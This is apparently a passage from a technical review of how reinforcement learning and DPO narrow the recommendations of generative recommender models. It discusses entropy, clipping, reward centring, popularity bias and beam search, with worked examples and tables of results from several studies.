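Clipping also affects entropy. With the usual limits, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.6 can reach 0.72 before its gradient disappears, while one at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, the model's entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018. Loosening the lower limit, which lets unlikely penalised tokens fall further, reduced entropy slightly, to 0.016. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same pattern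 from first-order formulas for the change in entropy. With the usual limits, entropy was also lower with more updates per batch, at 0.118 with one, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

The covariance formula holds for any softmax policy, including a recommender's. The fitted curve is specific to entropy per token in models that write long answers, where a checker can accept many different texts that reach the right solution. A recommender whose reward comes from the log is rewarded for only one item, so its accuracy may not follow the same curve.

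### Evidence from recommenders

Dereventsov and colleagues compared policy-gradient methods with Q-learning on tasks much simpler than generating semantic IDs. A Q-learning agent learns to predict each action's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. Their simplest experiment used images of handwritten digits, with the ten labels as the actions and a reward of 1 for the correct one. Both agents took about as long to master the task. For most of training, though, the policy-gradient agent never predicted 2, 7 or 8.

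The update rules explain the difference. When the policy-gradient agent guesses correctly on an image s, it changes the logit of each label k for any other image x by

λ(1[k = a] − π(k | s))⟨s, x⟩,

where a is the label it guessed, λ is the step size and ⟨s, x⟩ measures how much the two images overlap. Pixel values can't be negative, so the overlap can't be either. A correct guess of 3 therefore raises the score of 3 and lowers the score of every other label on every image that overlaps with s at all. A wrong guess changes nothing, because its reward is zero and this simple version has no baseline. The Q-learning agent changes only the score of the label it tried, moving it towards the observed reward. An early run of successes therefore doesn't push down the labels it hasn't tried.

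In a recommender, a reward for showing *Arrival* to Ana also raises the probability of showing it to everyone whose history the model represents similarly. The covariance formula leaves this effect out because it treats each user separately. GRPO has a baseline, which the digit example lacks, but a recommender trained with it still shares weights across users.

Dereventsov and colleagues repeated the comparison in simulations with 50 songs from a Spotify chart, 50 advertised products and 100 suggestions for changing behaviour, evaluating each on 10,000 simulated users. The two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, tended to have lower entropy than the Q-learning method, DQN. These catalogues are tiny by current standards, and Dereventsov and colleagues plot the results as curves without giving numerical values.

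The entropy they plot is also pooled over all users. In the digit experiment, the Q-learning agent always picked a single label for each image, so its entropy per image was zero. Its pooled entropy was high only because different images got different labels. The experiments are therefore better evidence that policy-gradient training makes recommendations more similar across users than that it makes the policy more certain about each user.

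Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct study of GRPO in generative recommenders. They compare how GRPO, four variants and their own method, GBPO (Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization), change the logits. For all six, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of code j is a coefficient times (π(j) − 1[j is the chosen code]). In GRPO the coefficient is proportional to ρÂ within the clipping limits and zero outside them.

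However, the multiplier on a penalised code has no upper limit. If the code's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.2 since the last frozen copy, ρ is 20 and the penalty is multiplied by 20. Zheng and colleagues replace the frozen copy only once per pass through the data, so the ratios have time to grow. In their training curves, sudden drops in accuracy coincided with spikes in the size of negative updates relative to positive ones.

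GBPO replaces the ratio with one whose denominator is never smaller than the current probability p for rewarded codes, or 1 − p for penalised ones. In the version that works code by code, the update is then at most proportional to 1 − p for a reward and to p for a penalty. Codes that are already nearly certain, or already nearly eliminated, hardly move. (The main experiments with semantic IDs use a version with one ratio per item, which has a looser limit on penalties.)

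Under GBPO, entropy still fell quickly at the start of training, then more slowly. This is consistent with the covariance formula, because GBPO changes the size of each update but not its direction, so a likely item that scores well still becomes more likely.

Zheng and colleagues ran each method three times in seven combinations of dataset and model. A run counted as collapsed if its validation HR@10 fell more than 0.02 below its best value, which is a severe loss of accuracy because the best checkpoints scored only about 0.04 to 0.09 on the test data. GRPO collapsed in all 21 of its runs, GRPO and its variants together in 88 of 105, and GBPO in none of its 21. In 75 of the 88 collapses, most of the drop came within a single pass through the data. These results are a good reason to distrust plain GRPO's stability at the settings they used, but they don't show whether recommendations narrowed,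 because Zheng and colleagues didn't measure diversity collapse. A run can lose accuracy while its recommendations become more varied, and narrowing can still occur in a run that GBPO keeps accurate.

### Sparse hits, repeated samples and shared codes

Three features of recommendation affect how far the results from reasoning models carry over.

**Sparse hits.** When the reward comes from the log, a group that misses the logged item provides no learning signal, so the policy learns mainly from users whose next choice already had a high probability. In a group of sixteen independent draws, an item with a probability of 0.1 appears 81% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.001 only 1.6%. In the *Paddington* case in the table, rewarding an unlikely item raises entropy, but such items are seldom drawn, so the updates that do happen tend to have a positive covariance.

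A scoring model that always rewards the best five candidates in a group leaves no group without a reward, but it still can't reward an item that never becomes a candidate. Generating more candidates may help. When Zheng and colleagues increased GRPO's group size from 8 to 128 on a dataset of toys, its HR@10 rose from 0.052 to 0.065, though they don't report entropy or coverage. With 32 candidates, GRPO's HR@10 was highest, at 0.064, when eight earned a reward, and fell to 0.055 when sixteen did.

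A recommender choosing among whole items can easily draw the same one many times, whereas a language model that writes long solutions rarely produces the same text twice. In a group of sixteen independent draws from Ana's policy, *Arrival* would appear about ten times and *Solaris* about three. If both are good, *Arrival* gets about three times as many positive updates, which is why the ordinary gradient favours the more common item.

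Many recommenders avoid duplicates by generating candidates with a beam search, as Zheng and colleagues do. Each item then appears once, however likely it is. Because the standardised advantages add up to zero, the first update moves each candidate's logit in proportion to its advantage, as the multiplicative update does. If the model scores whole items, two equally good films keep the same ratio of probabilities, and the drift towards the more common one largely disappears. But a beam search is nearly deterministic, so an item just below the cut-off is never tried, whereas random sampling would eventually include it.

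Jin and colleagues' result about positive advantages is also less likely to apply to recommenders when the candidates are distinct. In their model, penalties fell mostly on likely tokens and so raised entropy. In a group of sixteen distinct items with one hit, fifteen items get a penalty. Most of them are already unlikely, and making them even less likely lowers entropy.

When films share codes, films that earn the same reward can lose probability at different rates. Suppose the candidates are *Arrival*, *Solaris*, *Heat* and *Paddington*, the first two have the same first code, and only *Solaris* earns a reward. Before standardisation, its advantage is 0.75 and that of each other film is −0.25. If the model scored whole films, the three unrewarded films would lose probability at the same relative rate. With codes, the logit of the shared first code moves by the sum of the two films' advantages,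 +0.5, while the first-code logits of *Heat* and *Paddington* each move by −0.25. The second code then shifts probability from *Arrival* to *Solaris*. Together, assuming that the logits at each position move independently, these effects make *Heat* and *Paddington* lose probability 3.7 times as fast as *Arrival*.

A hit therefore protects an item's neighbours while the rest of the catalogue loses probability. If a user's hits come mostly from one region, entropy at the first code can fall quickly while the later codes remain varied. The policy can then still recommend many similar items after losing whole categories, which is one reason to record entropy separately for each code.

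### Ordinary learning and premature narrowing

Learning usually lowers a policy's entropy. When Ana's policy stops recommending *Heat* and *Paddington* because they have repeatedly earned no reward, the drop in entropy is ordinary learning. The drop is premature when the policy abandons an item before trying it often enough to know its value, or abandons one of two equally good items. The digit agent's loss of entropy was premature because it failed to predict 2, 7 and 8, which were the correct labels for about three images in ten. Its entropy recovered near the end of training once it began to use those labels.

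The speed at which entropy falls is a poor guide to whether training is going well. In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the improvement in accuracy came during the steepest fall in entropy. *What Broke & Why* reports low-entropy runs in which the policy was sharpening productively, and a high-entropy run in which accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It recommends reading entropy alongside validation results. Entropy that keeps falling long after accuracy has levelled off is more suspicious, because the policy is becoming more certain without choosing any better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how this can happen when language models concentrate probability on answers to questions they have already solved.

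This is harder to judge in recommenders, because validation data usually contain only one next item per user. A policy can drop dozens of films that Ana would have enjoyed without losing measured accuracy, as long as it keeps the one she happened to watch. Top-ten accuracy can even improve while the policy loses good items further down, as Chen and colleagues found on office products. A more informative check is to measure how often users in held-out data later chose items that the supervised starting policy ranked highly but the tuned policy dropped. If they chose the dropped items about as often as their replacements, the narrowing brought no benefit.

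Even a policy that passes this check may be narrower than its owner wants. In the example of *Arrival* and *Solaris* at 60% and 40%, recommending only *Arrival* earns the most reward, however carefully the policy explores. Larger groups, looser clipping limits and bounded gradients can prevent premature narrowing, but they do not change which policy earns the most reward. To keep recommending *Solaris*, the service has to change the objective or the way it builds lists from the policy.

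## How direct preference optimisation concentrates recommendations

DPO can concentrate recommendations to a degree that depends on how often each item appears as the preferred or the rejected item in the training pairs, and on a constant called β. Because the set of pairs is fixed, an item's probability can't fall relative to other items' merely because the policy seldom samples it.

### The DPO and S-DPO losses

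DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy under that objective is

π*(i | x) = π_ref(i | x) exp(r(x, i) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, i) = s(x, i) + β log Z(x), with

s(x, i) = β log [π(i | x) / π_ref(i | x)].

A policy therefore implies a reward for every item, and DPO can train the policy directly instead of fitting a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user prefers item w to item l with probability σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The Z terms cancel, and the loss is

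L_DPO = −log σ(s(x, w) − s(x, l)), averaged over pairs.

Suppose Ana chose *Solaris* and the training set pairs it with *Heat*. If the model scores whole films, the update raises the logit of *Solaris*, lowers that of *Heat* by the same amount and doesn't change the others. The step is proportional to β(1 − σ(s(x, w) − s(x, l))), so it shrinks as the gap between the two films' scores grows.

Recommenders have many possible rejected items for each choice. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended the loss to a whole set R of them:

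L_S-DPO = −log { exp s(x, w) / [exp s(x, w) + Σ exp s(x, l)] }, summing over l in R.

With one rejected item, the S-DPO loss is the same as the DPO loss. With several, it most strongly penalises those whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model. On film data, a language model trained by S-DPO with three randomly drawn rejected items picked the right film from a list of candidates 52.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% when trained by DPO with one.

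### The optimal policy

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let p(i | x) be item i's share of the preferred items for history x, and q(i | x) its share of the rejected ones. Then

π*(i | x) ∝ π_ref(i | x) [p(i | x) / q(i | x)]^(1/β).

Comparing two films shows the reasoning. *Arrival* beats *Solaris* in a share of pairs proportional to p(*Arrival*)q(*Solaris*), and loses in a share proportional to p(*Solaris*)q(*Arrival*). Setting each film's reward to log(p/q) makes the Bradley–Terry model match these frequencies exactly. Substituting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives the result, which has the same form as the multiplicative update in the covariance account of entropy loss, with log(p/q) as the advantage and 1/β as the step size.

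The theorem assumes that, for a given history, the rejected item doesn't depend on which item the user preferred. It also assumes that the model can give every item its own reward for every history, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that every item appears at least occasionally as both the preferred and the rejected item. Real logs break this last assumption, because they usually contain one next item per history. The exact optimum would then give that item all the probability, whatever the value of β. In practice, the model shares weights between similar histories and training stops early, so p is better understood as a frequency among users whom the model represents alike.

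Suppose there are only two films, *Arrival* and *Solaris*. Users like Ana chose *Arrival* twice as often as *Solaris*, and both appear equally often as the rejected film in the training set. The optimum multiplies the odds on *Arrival* by 2^(1/β). The table gives the result for a reference policy that starts with equal probabilities and for one that has already learned the 2-to-1 preference.

| β | Odds from an equal start | Entropy (bits) | Odds from a 2-to-1 start | Entropy (bits) |
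|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 2 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.98 | 2.8 to 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.92 | 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 8 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.01 | 2,048 to 1 | 0.01 |

Gao and colleagues warn mainly about values of β between 0 and 1. But a recommender normally starts DPO from a supervised model that has already learned which items users choose more often, so the 2-to-1 columns are more realistic. In those columns, even a β of 2 makes the policy more lopsided than the users' choices. If the supervised model matches p and the rejected items are uniform, the optimum is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), which in effect counts popularity twice.

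The bottom row shows the risk of copying settings from language-model projects, where a β of 0.1 is common. Recommender researchers mostly use higher values because they give better accuracy. Chen, Tan and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 5 and chose 1 after finding that low values reduced both accuracy and the share of valid answers.

Gao and colleagues also blame the direction of the KL divergence in DPO's objective, which tends to favour the peaks of a distribution over its full breadth. This matters when the model is too limited to represent the optimum, whereas the exponent 1/β sharpens the policy even when the model can represent the optimum perfectly.

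### Why the choice of rejected items matters

Most recommender work draws rejected items uniformly from the catalogue, so all items are rejected about equally often, but popular items are preferred far more often than niche ones. Ignoring users' histories, 10,000 pairs over a catalogue of 1,000 films would put each film on the rejected side about ten times. A blockbuster that users chose 200 times would have a ratio p/q of 20, and a niche film that they chose twice would have a ratio of 0.2. The optimum multiplies the blockbuster's odds against the niche film by 100 at a β of 1, and by 10,000 at a β of 0.5.

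If the training set instead draws its rejected films in proportion to their overall popularity P(i), the ratio becomes p(i | x) / P(i). A film now gains only if users with Ana's history choose it more often than users in general do. The average log of this ratio is the mutual information between history and chosen item, so this way of sampling rewards personalisation. Raising β can't do the same, because it weakens everything DPO learns, including Ana's particular tastes. With popularity-weighted rejection, though, the ratios for rare films are noisy because they rest on very few choices.

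Adding more rejected items doesn't remove the bias either. Given one preferred item and several independent draws from q, each item's chance of being the preferred one is proportional to its p/q, by Bayes' rule. S-DPO therefore has the same optimum as DPO, although training may approach it differently.

For semantic IDs, the choice of rejected items also determines which codes DPO trains. An item's log-probability is a sum over its codes, so if the two items in a pair share their first code, that code's contribution cancels and DPO adjusts only the later ones. Rejected items drawn uniformly will usually differ from the preferred item at the first code, so much of the training moves probability between broad regions of the catalogue, towards the popular ones.

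Gao and colleagues tested the popularity effect in a simple setting, with 100 items in five popularity groups and no user histories. Supervised training slightly favoured the most popular group. DPO with random rejected items then shifted almost all recommendations to that group. This setting is the most favourable case for the theorem, because without histories the model can learn only popularity.

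### SPRec's remedy

SPRec uses the model's own recommendations as the rejected items. Each round has three steps:

1. Generate a recommendation for each training history with the current model, and pair it as the rejected item with the item that the user chose.
2. Train the model on the chosen items alone, as in ordinary supervised training.
3. Train it with DPO on the pairs.

Items that the model recommends too often now turn up frequently on the rejected side. Setting both q and the reference to the current policy π_t, and ignoring the supervised step, turns the theorem into

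π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1 − 1/β) p^(1/β).

At a β of 1, the policy returns to p, the distribution of users' choices, in a single round. At 0.5 it overshoots. If users choose *Arrival* twice as often as *Solaris* and the policy starts at even odds, the odds move to 4 to 1, then back to even, and keep alternating. Below 0.5 the swings grow. Real training makes only one pass per round and stops well short of each optimum, which should dampen the swings. The formula also implies that the remedy corrects a policy that is more concentrated than the logs, but it gives no reason to expect the remedy to make a policy broader than they are.

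Gao and colleagues tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on 4,096 interactions from each of four datasets. They ran five rounds, each on a random half of the data. For each of about 1,000 test histories, the model generated one title, which they matched to a real item. They measured distinct recommendations as a share of all recommendations, and the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items. The table compares SPRec with a supervised model, S-DPO, and a version of SPRec that uses random rejected items.

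| Measure | Dataset | Supervised | S-DPO | SPRec, random rejected items | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct recommendations | MovieLens | 19.4% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| | Goodreads | 14.2% | 15.8% | 13.8% | 20.9% |
| | CDs and vinyl | 32.0% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| | Steam | 19.4% | 20.8% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Share of top three items | MovieLens | 25.6% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 15.1% |
| | Goodreads | 31.7% | 32.7% | 33.8% | 21.7% |
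| | CDs and vinyl | 26.0% | 21.2% | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| | Steam | 39.1% | 35.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| NDCG@5 | MovieLens | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| | Goodreads | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| | CDs and vinyl | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| | Steam | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

SPRec gave more distinct recommendations than the supervised model on all four datasets and cut the top three items' share of recommendations by roughly a third or more. The comparison with random rejected items is the most informative, because only the rejected items differ. On MovieLens and Goodreads, most or all of the gain in diversity came from using the model's own outputs as the rejected items, but on Steam random items did equally well.

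However, S-DPO was hardly more concentrated than the supervised model, and on Steam it was less concentrated. The near-total collapse in the test without histories did not recur when the model was given histories. Most of the concentration in these experiments was already present after supervised training, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge leaving that source of bias for later work.

The differences in accuracy are less certain. On MovieLens, SPRec ranked the chosen item in its top five for 3.9% of test histories, compared with 3.5% for the supervised model, a gap of about four users. On Goodreads, SPRec was less accurate than the version with random rejected items. Removing the supervised step raised distinct recommendations on MovieLens to 30.2% but lowered NDCG@5 to 0.015.

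Gao and colleagues present SPRec as a way to reduce filter bubbles, but they calculate diversity from one recommendation per history. Their figures therefore measure how similar recommendations are across users, not whether any user's exposure narrows over time.

### Later changes to DPO

Several 2026 papers change which pairs DPO learns from, or how strongly it learns from them, mostly to improve accuracy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, compared three ways of choosing the rejected item on a dataset of toys. Choosing random items gave an NDCG@5 of 0.0491, slightly below the 0.0495 without DPO. Always choosing the model's highest-scoring wrong item gave 0.0497, and drawing at random from its top 50 gave 0.0521. They argue that the highest-scoring item is often one that the user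 would have liked but never saw, so rejecting it every time is harmful. Drawing from the top 50 also rejects items that the model ranks highly, as SPRec does, and should counter concentration, but they measured only accuracy.

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that DPO increased recommendations of items in the most popular groups and reduced those in the least popular. They treat popularity as one example of a spurious correlation, along with seasons and events such as lockdowns. They argue that DPO gives more and more weight to any feature that is more common among preferred items than rejected ones. Their proof is sound for the first update, when every pair has the same influence on the gradient. Later, pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence, and the growth can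 stop, as it does in the SPRec theorem at a reward of log(p/q).

Zhao and colleagues' method, CausalDPO, groups training examples by the model's internal representations and penalises differences in its outputs between groups. On a test set of Yelp reviews with popularity balanced across items, its HR@10 was 1.53%, compared with 1.02% for SPRec and 0.76% for S-DPO. It was also more accurate on rarely chosen items. These results suggest that CausalDPO relies less on popularity, though Zhao and colleagues don't report how widely its recommendations were spread across the catalogue.

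*Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference optimization collapse" to mean a fall in accuracy as the number of rejected items grows, which is easy to confuse with diversity collapse. With DMPO, a variant of DPO that averages over the rejected items, accuracy on music data fell from 63.3% with three rejected items to 58.5% with fifteen, because items the model already ranked low dominated the gradient. S-DPO, which gives more weight to the harder items, kept improving up to nineteen rejected items.

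Their method, DynamicPO, keeps only the rejected items that the model scores above or close to the preferred one, and lowers β for the hardest of them. By the logic of the SPRec theorem, rejecting the model's favourites counteracts concentration, but lowering β could increase it by letting the policy move further from the reference. Hu and colleagues can't tell which effect is larger, because they test the model by having it pick one item from a list of 21, which doesn't show what it would recommend from the whole catalogue.

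None of these papers measures policy entropy for individual users, so the entropy figures in the β example remain predictions. The closest measurement is in *Affective Music Recommendation* (2026), for which Chan, Bannister and colleagues tuned a wellness service's recommender on pairs of songs. In each pair, the rejected song was one the listener had received badly, and the preferred song was the candidate with the best predicted effect on the listener's mood. They then simulated five-song sessions and computed the entropy of all the pooled recommendations as a fraction of the catalogue's entropy.

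After DPO, this pooled entropy rose from 0.450 to 0.478, but coverage fell from 2.9% to 2.2% of the catalogue, and the songs within each session became more alike. Chan and colleagues conclude that the tuned policy used a smaller part of the catalogue but used it more evenly. Anyone monitoring only the pooled entropy would have thought that DPO had broadened the recommendations, when the number of different songs shown had fallen by about a quarter.

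## Finding what is narrowing the recommendations

Narrow recommendations can come from the supervised starting model, the reward, the optimiser or the decoder. The optimiser here means the update rule and its settings, such as the learning rate and clipping limits, and the decoder turns the policy's probabilities into a list. An entropy bonus most directly counters the optimiser's tendency to concentrate probability on items that are already likely. Flattening the probabilities may barely change users' lists if the reward favours the same few items for everyone or the decoder discards whole regions of the catalogue.

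### A reward that narrows exposure

The November 2026 study of collaborative-filtering rewards by Li and colleagues is the most careful attempt to isolate a cause. They used Amazon reviews of beauty products (15,750 test users and 7,819 items) and sports goods (19,679 users and 10,052 items). After supervised training, they tuned a language model with half a billion parameters for 400 steps of GRPO. The reward for each candidate was its score from SASRec, a small conventional recommender trained on the same histories and frozen during tuning.

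On Beauty with semantic IDs, the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 1,317 to 837. HR@10 went from 8.51% to 8.43%, a difference that could be due to chance, so anyone tracking only HR@10 would have missed the collapse. On Sports, the number of distinct first-ranked items fell from 840 to 169, and HR@10 fell from 4.73% to 4.18%.

SASRec's own rankings were far more varied. When it ranked the whole catalogue for the same users, it put 3,407 different items first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. A policy that maximised this reward perfectly would show each user the item SASRec scores highest, so its recommendations would be just as varied. The collapse must therefore come from how the policy learns from the scores.

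To find out which part of the score was responsible, Li and colleagues split it in two:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i).

Here m(i) is item i's average score over many users' histories, and ε(u, i) is the remainder, which is specific to user u. The averages were estimated from 4,000 training histories before tuning began.

Suppose the scoring model gives *Arrival* 5 and *Solaris* 6 for Ana, and *Arrival* 7 and *Solaris* 2 for Ben. The best policy shows Ana *Solaris* and Ben *Arrival*, for an average reward of 6.5. But *Arrival* averages 6 and *Solaris* 4, so a policy that shows everyone *Arrival* earns 6 without learning anything about either user. Subtracting each film's average score gives Ana −1 for *Arrival* and +2 for *Solaris*, and Ben +1 for *Arrival* and −2 for *Solaris*. Showing everyone the same film, whichever it is, now earns an average of 0, while the personalised policy earns 1.5.

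GRPO's own baseline subtracts the same number from every candidate in a user's group, so the reward gap between *Arrival* and *Solaris* stays the same. Subtracting a different number for each item changes which policy earns the most reward.

Li and colleagues then tuned the same supervised model on each part separately, and on several control rewards. The figures below are for semantic IDs and are averages over three runs.

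| Reward used in tuning | Distinct first-ranked items, Beauty | HR@10, Beauty | Distinct first-ranked items, Sports | HR@10, Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (supervised start) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Match with the log, plus a ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| SASRec score, KL penalty ten times larger | 847 | 8.43% | 192 | 4.26% |
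| Item average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Remainder only (centred score) | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Standardised score | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Training on the item averages alone left 32 distinct first-ranked items on Beauty, and training on the remainder alone left 1,830. Mixtures of the two gave results in between. Doubling the weight of the averages cut the number to 358, while halving it gave 1,349 items and an HR@10 of 8.50%, both about the same as the supervised start. This is strong evidence that the averages contribute to the collapse. The reason may be that they push every user's recommendations in the same direction, so a model with shared weights learns them quickly, whereas the remainder helps only once the model can distinguish between users. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

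An item's popularity, measured by its number of interactions, explains only 38% of the variation in SASRec's averages on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

On Sports, centring still left fewer distinct first-ranked items than the supervised start. Standardisation also divides each centred score by the standard deviation of that item's scores across users, with a minimum divisor so that tiny deviations don't make the result very large. Without this step, items whose scores vary a lot can earn unusually large rewards from some users. The centred policy on Sports favoured such items. Its first-ranked items were on average at the 86th percentile for variability, compared with the 71st after standardisation. On Beauty the percentiles were 65th and 63rd, and standardisation made little further difference there.

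Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other scoring models, and with IDs that give each item a single code of its own. The raw score narrowed exposure in all sixteen combinations of scoring model, dataset and ID scheme, and both corrections gave broader exposure than the raw score did in every case.

### Who lost accuracy

Overall accuracy on Beauty changed little, but HR@10 fell from 3.46% to 3.15% for users whose next item was moderately popular, between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the catalogue. On Sports, HR@10 for this group fell from 1.23% to 0.54%, or from about 93 users with a hit to 41. The single-code versions lost 28% of their hits in this group on Beauty and 47% on Sports. Standardisation raised the semantic-ID figures to 4.01% on Beauty and 1.49% on Sports, both above the supervised starting point.

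The corrections also reduce accuracy. On Beauty with semantic IDs, centring lowered overall HR@10 by 0.38 percentage points from the supervised start, or about 60 users, a statistically significant drop in every run. Most of the loss relative to the raw score was among users who went on to choose popular items, for whom HR@10 was 14.2% with the standardised score and 15.6% with the raw one. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much the service values correctly recommending less obvious items.

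### What the controls rule out

A random reward carries no information about items, so any narrowing it causes must come from the optimiser. It had almost no effect at the learning rates in the main comparisons, but the result changed when Li and colleagues varied the learning rate for the single-code models. The table gives the number of distinct first-ranked items, which was 857 on Beauty and 463 on Sports before tuning.

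| Dataset | Reward | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Random | 858 | 878 | 793 |
| | SASRec score | 776 | 544 | 482 |
| | Centred score | 841 | 829 | 873 |
| | Item average only | 705 | 346 | 194 |
| Sports | Random | 460 | 459 | 356 |
| | SASRec score | 337 | 168 | 133 |
| | Centred score | 385 | 266 | 241 |
| | Item average only | 326 | 130 | 50 |

At the highest rate, the random reward cut distinct first-ranked items by 7% on Beauty and 23% on Sports. *Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a partial explanation. By the covariance formula, a random reward leaves entropy unchanged on average, because it has no correlation with the policy's probabilities. But that formula ignores terms in the square of the step size η. Without clipping, the average change in entropy from a random reward is approximately

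ΔH ≈ −cΦη²,

where c depends on the group size and Φ on the shape of the policy. With two items, Φ is positive and entropy falls as long as the likelier item has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, entropy rises. If η is proportional to the learning rate, going from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ makes the effect of each update about eleven times larger. Clipping matters as well. When a mathematics model trained on random rewards, its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. These results concern entropy in language models, so they give a reason to suspect a high learning rate but don't predict how many items will lose first place.

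Even if a random reward causes no narrowing, the optimiser could still contribute to it. Updates from a random reward mostly cancel out, so the policy stays close to where it started, whereas an informative reward moves it much further. The covariance effect, in which likely items earn higher advantages and become likelier still, also appears only with an informative reward. The reward based on the log is therefore a useful second control. Training on it used the same GRPO method and a higher learning rate than training on the SASRec reward, yet the number of distinct first-ranked items rose by 26% on Beauty and fell by only 6% on Sports, so GRPO doesn't inevitably narrow exposure across users, at least over 400 steps.

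The result for the larger KL penalty is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty was still small. The weight rose from 0.001 to 0.01, so a policy that had moved one nat from the reference would incur a penalty of only 0.01, while standardised advantages are typically around 1. A much larger weight might have preserved more variety, but probably by preventing the policy from learning much.

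None of the main comparisons includes an entropy bonus, so it is unknown whether one would have prevented the collapse or how it would compare with centring. Li and colleagues measured exposure and accuracy after tuning, but not policy entropy or filter bubbles.

### Popularity bias in the supervised start

Some recommenders are narrow before reinforcement learning begins. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined three generative recommenders trained to imitate logged choices. The most popular 20% of items (the head) made up more than 97% of recommendations. One of the models, LC-Rec, recommended 24,212 head items and 560 items from the remaining 80% (the tail).

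In their explanation, supervised training moves a code's vector towards the user's when the code is the right answer, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the code. When the code is wrong, training moves its vector away in proportion to p. Codes that belong mainly to tail items are seldom the right answer, so most of their updates push them away, which Yin and colleagues call gradient starvation. The effect can compound over an item's codes. If the model overrates the head by a factor of 1.5 at each of three codes, it underrates a tail item by a factor of about 3.4 overall.

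The compounding is arithmetic, but the first step is less certain. Updates that lower a code's probability shrink as that probability falls, and they balance the updates that raise it when its probability matches how often the code is correct. A rare code should therefore end up with a low probability, but not necessarily one that is too low. Yin and colleagues reach a negative average update by treating the rare positive updates as negligible, which assumes part of what they want to show. Head items can also dominate lists even if the probabilities are accurate, because a service that sorts by probability shows only the most likely items.

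The imbalance is well documented, whatever its cause. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on recommendation data made popularity bias worse. Using a larger model helps only partly. When Yin and colleagues increased LC-Rec from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average popularity of its recommendations fell by a third. Its HR@10 for tail items rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, compared with an overall HR@10 of 11.7% at the larger size.

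Yin and colleagues' own model, Ghost, changes both the item codes and the supervised loss. Each tail item inherits the codes of the most similar head item and adds codes of its own. When the logged item is in the tail, the loss also penalises probability given to similar head items. Tail items then made up 38% of recommendations instead of 2%, while the overall hit rate fell by about 7% relative to LC-Rec's.

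Research on language models suggests that the last stage of training isn't necessarily to blame for a loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much sixteen answers to the same prompt differed in meaning after each stage of training two versions of the language model Olmo 3. In the version trained to reason at length, supervised training removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, supervised training removed 38%, DPO 23% and reinforcement learning 5%. Both versions went through the same sequence of methods with different data, so the data probably influenced where diversity was lost. In the SPRec experiments on recommenders, most of the concentration that Gao and colleagues measured was also already there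 after supervised training.

### Beam search and hidden concentration

The decoder can also make lists more alike than the policy's probabilities warrant. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this in *Decoding Matters*, for recommenders that generate item titles as text. These systems divided a title's log-probability by its length to avoid penalising long titles. But some words are almost certain once the previous ones have appeared, so they add length while barely lowering the title's probability. For example, a two-word title with a log-probability of −2.0 scores −1.0 per word. A four-word title with one of −2.4 scores −0.6, so it ranks higher despite being less likely.

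Bao and colleagues also found that the ten titles in a list often began with the same words and that the lists covered fewer categories than SASRec's. Their method, D3, drops the division by length and mixes in scores from a recommender that doesn't use text. On video games, HR@10 rose from 6.1% to 7.7%, and most of that gain came from dropping the division. Raising the temperature also increased diversity, but it lowered accuracy on five of six datasets. The length problem doesn't arise when all semantic IDs have the same number of codes, and Kong and colleagues generate candidates without the division.

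Similar items can still fill a beam. *MindRec* (2025) tested three versions of beam search on art supplies, and the standard version was the least accurate and diverse. The best version penalised sequences that shared many codes with those already selected.

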